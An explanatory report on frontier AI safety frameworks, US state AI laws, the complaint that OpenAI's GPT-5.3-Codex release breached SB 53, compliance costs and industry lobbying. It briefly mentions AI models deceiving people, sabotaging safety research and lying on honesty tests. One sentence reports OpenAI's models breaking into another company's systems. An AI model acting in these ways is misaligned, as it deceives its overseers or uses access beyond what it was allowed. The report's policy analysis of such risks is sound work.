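Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers any model subject to the EU's AI Act, SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a global document organized by dangerous capability, not by jurisdiction. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is also general, but parts of it closely follow SB 53. For example, Meta promises to give authorities summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and to let employees report dangers anonymously and receive updates.

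xAI (2025) stated in December that its framework complied with SB 53. xAI (2026) replaced that version in June with one based on the EU's Code of Practice, a guide to complying with the AI Act, and dropped the reference to California's law.

European rules have shaped the other frameworks too. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, compared the laws and listed "harmful manipulation" as a risk in the EU code but not in SB 53. The frameworks of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI all include it. If Congress displaced the state laws, European rules would still require companies that operate in Europe to write safety frameworks. But the companies would have to publish less, because the EU code requires only a public summary, and only where one is necessary to assess or reduce risk.

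| Company | Version | Laws it is written for | When a model may be too dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | December 2025 | SB 53 and other requirements | Tests capabilities in tiers and applies safeguards |
| OpenAI | May 2026 | SB 53, EU code and other frontier laws | Does not release it unless further safeguards reduce the risk enough |
| Google | April 2026 | General | Releases it only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable |
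| Meta | Version 2 | General | Develops or releases it once it has put safeguards in place and validated them |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | SB 53, RAISE Act, EU AI Act | Pauses development and release if it cannot reduce the risk enough |
| xAI | June 2026 | Mainly the EU code | Proceeds only if it judges the risk acceptable |

### How firm the promises are

Most of these commitments depend on the company's own judgment of what is acceptable. Google may take competitors' models into account, reasoning that its own model adds little danger if a similar one with few safeguards is already public. Microsoft's promise to pause is stricter, but the company is still researching how to test for loss of control and how much of that risk to accept.

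xAI's first framework was easier to check. It promised to release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a test of honesty. The second limit was lax, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would have passed. But an attorney general could have compared both limits with test results. The June version contains no numerical limits and does not name the tests that xAI will use.

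Whatever xAI's reason for the change, SB 53 gives developers an incentive to be vague, because a vague promise is harder to break. New York's RAISE Act may limit this from January 2027, because it requires large developers to describe their approach "in detail". xAI's statement that it "utilizes a set of benchmarks" would be hard to defend under that standard.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, found in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that the major companies had published fuller frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached, but that these had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules on who makes decisions. Such a framework can still comply with SB 53, which sets no minimum level of safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies a much more demanding standard, with 65 criteria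 adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53 came in February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated it a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that made a separate complaint about OpenAI in September, argued that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. This account draws on Nolan (2026), *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

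OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read its framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal safety advisers had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report it published with the model.

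The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not be sure the model lacked this autonomy, because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI had said that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the framework was clearly worded and that OpenAI had not followed it. He was not neutral, since Encode was one of SB 53's sponsors, according to a California Legislature analysis.

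OpenAI's best evidence is that it disclosed its interpretation in the model's safety report at release, before the complaint. But a safety report for one model is a poor place to settle what a general promise means, and SB 53 would have let OpenAI rewrite the promise openly. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law only requires companies to follow a plan of their own choosing and be honest about it.

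The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned three months earlier that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The complaint fits that description because it came from outsiders comparing public documents. Illinois's law would require an independent auditor to examine this kind of dispute every year from 2028.

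A similar complaint would be harder to make now. In its May framework, which it designates as binding in California, OpenAI promises safeguards "as appropriate" and describes most of its loss-of-control categories as exploratory. Its more specific promises remain in the Preparedness Framework, which it presents as its own policy.

### How employers and vendors responded

New York City's hiring law provides the best evidence of how employers behave when they can decide whether a rule applies to them. In *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the research institute Data & Society checked 391 employers and found that 18, about 5%, had posted bias audits. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether an employer's tool carries enough weight in its decisions to need an audit, so the other 373 did not necessarily break the law.

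A company that operates nationally can follow the strictest state's rule everywhere or offer different features in different states. The cheaper choice depends on what the rule requires. Suppose an employer receives 100,000 applications a year, 2,000 of them from Colorado residents. If 2% of applicants ask for human review and each review costs $20:

| | Requests | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human review for everyone | 2,000 | $40,000 |
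| Human review for Colorado residents only | 40 | $800 |

The employer saves money by offering the right only in Colorado, unless running a separate process costs more than $39,200 a year. Publishing a safety framework costs the same no matter how many states require it, so frontier developers have more reason than employers to follow one national standard.

Some rules for hiring tools are still easy to apply everywhere. California requires employers to keep records for four years and Colorado for three, so an employer can keep all of them for four. Illinois's ban on using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups takes little effort to follow in other states, and a vendor would probably prefer to maintain one version of its model.

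A developer can also withdraw a product, or one use of it. Colorado's replacement law encourages developers to withdraw a single use, because it exempts general-purpose chatbots whose makers prohibit using them for important decisions about people. Withdrawing the whole product makes more sense when a company cannot tell which customers a rule covers. Anthropic withdrew Mythos and Fable completely in June 2026, but in response to federal export controls, not a state law.

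Waiting to comply has spared companies unnecessary work in Colorado, where the legislature delayed the original act and then replaced it before it took effect. An employer that spent early 2026 designing annual impact assessments and reports to the attorney general was preparing for duties that the replacement law dropped.

The rest of that work is still useful. The Denver employer still needs a list of its AI tools, documentation from the Texas vendor, notices for applicants, and a way to correct errors and review decisions. An impact assessment can also help it find discrimination that other laws prohibit. But companies have learned from the repeated changes to delay the most expensive preparations, and business groups are again asking for more time.

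### What starts in January 2027

| Date | Who | New duties |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Frontier developers in New York | Transparency reports and incident reports within 72 hours; for large developers, also a framework and a disclosure statement |
| January 1, 2027 | Frontier developers in Illinois | Transparency reports and incident reports within 72 hours; for large developers, also a disclosure statement |
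| January 1, 2027 | Developers and deployers of decision tools in Colorado | Documentation, notices, explanations, corrections, human review and records |
| January 1, 2027 | Businesses covered by California's privacy law | Notices, explanations and, in many cases, an opt-out for automated decisions |
| From January 2027 | California agencies | First annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports under SB 53 |
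| January 1, 2028 | Large frontier developers in Illinois | Framework and annual independent audit |

The disclosure statements are the most urgent new paperwork for frontier developers, because a large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current one. Both states set the penalty at $1,000 a day, so a developer that filed 30 days late would owe up to $30,000 in each.

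Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* advises developers to check whether they can reuse their existing frameworks in New York. In Illinois, a lab can use 2027 to collect the evidence an auditor will need. According to METR, a company that becomes a large developer later will get 90 days before Illinois's audit requirement applies.

Employers in Colorado can already draft notices and train reviewers, but they may have to revise the notices and the training once the attorney general adopts the final rules.

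### The cost of a duty and the cost of differences

Arguments about a "patchwork" of state laws often combine the cost of complying with a law and the extra cost of complying differently in each state. A uniform federal law would remove only the extra cost.

In the earlier example, a vendor with $5 million in revenue spent $50,000 on each of ten state laws, or $500,000 in total. That assumed it could reuse none of its work. If it could reuse 60%, the first law would cost $50,000 and each of the other nine $20,000:

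$50,000 + (9 × $20,000) = $230,000.

That is 4.6% of its revenue instead of 10%. A single federal law as strict as the state laws would save the vendor $180,000. Abolishing all the rules would save $230,000, but the additional $50,000 would come from removing the protection.

The best-known estimates in this dispute do not measure the extra cost of differences between state laws. Colorado's budget figure for its new law covers only the state government's own work, and most of the trade group CCIA's $600 billion estimate is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

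The frameworks provide indirect evidence that differences between jurisdictions' rules are a small burden on frontier developers. Microsoft revised its framework in February 2026, after the EU, California and New York had settled their rules. The change log lists new risk categories, a different schedule for updates and a scope that matches the regulations, but no change for one state alone. OpenAI promises in its framework to report incidents "within the required deadlines", so New York's 72-hour deadline does not require a change to the document.

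Several other sources support this. CSIS found that frontier laws increasingly agree on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic reported "considerable overlap" in the core requirements of the voluntary commitments it had joined. However, the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes some of New York's provisions as a "marked departure" from California's. New York's filings and fees do add to developers' obligations, but only slightly for the largest ones.

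Illinois's audit will probably cost companies more than any of the current differences in deadlines or forms. Most of that expense comes from the audit itself, so companies would also pay it under a federal law that required the same audit.

Differences between state laws matter more for hiring software than for frontier models, because states cover different hiring tools and give applicants different rights. The cost argument for a uniform rule is therefore stronger for hiring software, although the bills in Congress have concentrated on frontier models.

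### What the companies lobbied for

The advocacy groups Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53. California Assembly staff called the bill's approach "very light-touch". Anthropic endorsed it, arguing that it would stop labs from quietly abandoning their existing practices as competition intensified.

That argument has merit, but it also served Anthropic's interests, because a law that requires what a company already does adds little to its compliance costs and may add more to its competitors'. Anthropic has long wanted a federal standard, so its confidential bill in Congress was not a complete reversal. However, the bill's original wording would have overridden some state laws.

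In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI has signed the code, so it would have qualified. California accepted a much narrower version, which lets a federal standard replace only the state's incident-reporting rules.

OpenAI's framework now achieves part of what the letter proposed, because one document serves both California and the EU. The important difference is in enforcement, since California might have had no power under OpenAI's proposal to act on the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI later changed its position and asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems.

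Meta called for federal preemption in 2025, warning that fragmented state laws could slow innovation and make compliance difficult, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). Meta's own framework weakens that argument for frontier-model laws, because it was written for general use and still follows much of SB 53. Meta could still reasonably worry about the many other state laws that affect its products.

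The same assessment found that xAI had taken no public position on SB 53, the RAISE Act or preemption by November 2025. Its objections are clearer from its lawsuits, which have challenged laws on training data and discrimination but apparently not the state laws on catastrophic risk.

Companies and their leaders have also funded election campaigns. Leading the Future, a political committee that favors a national framework over separate state rules, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In November 2025 it chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target in a congressional race. Meta started its own committees to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry.

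In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a rival group that supports AI safeguards and opposes preempting state laws unless Congress passes stronger protections. That condition is hard to reconcile with the preemption wording in the bill Anthropic was circulating by October. The donation by Brockman, OpenAI's president, was personal, and OpenAI is not formally responsible for it. But he was helping to fund a campaign against the RAISE Act's sponsor a few months before OpenAI published a framework for "various frontier AI laws".
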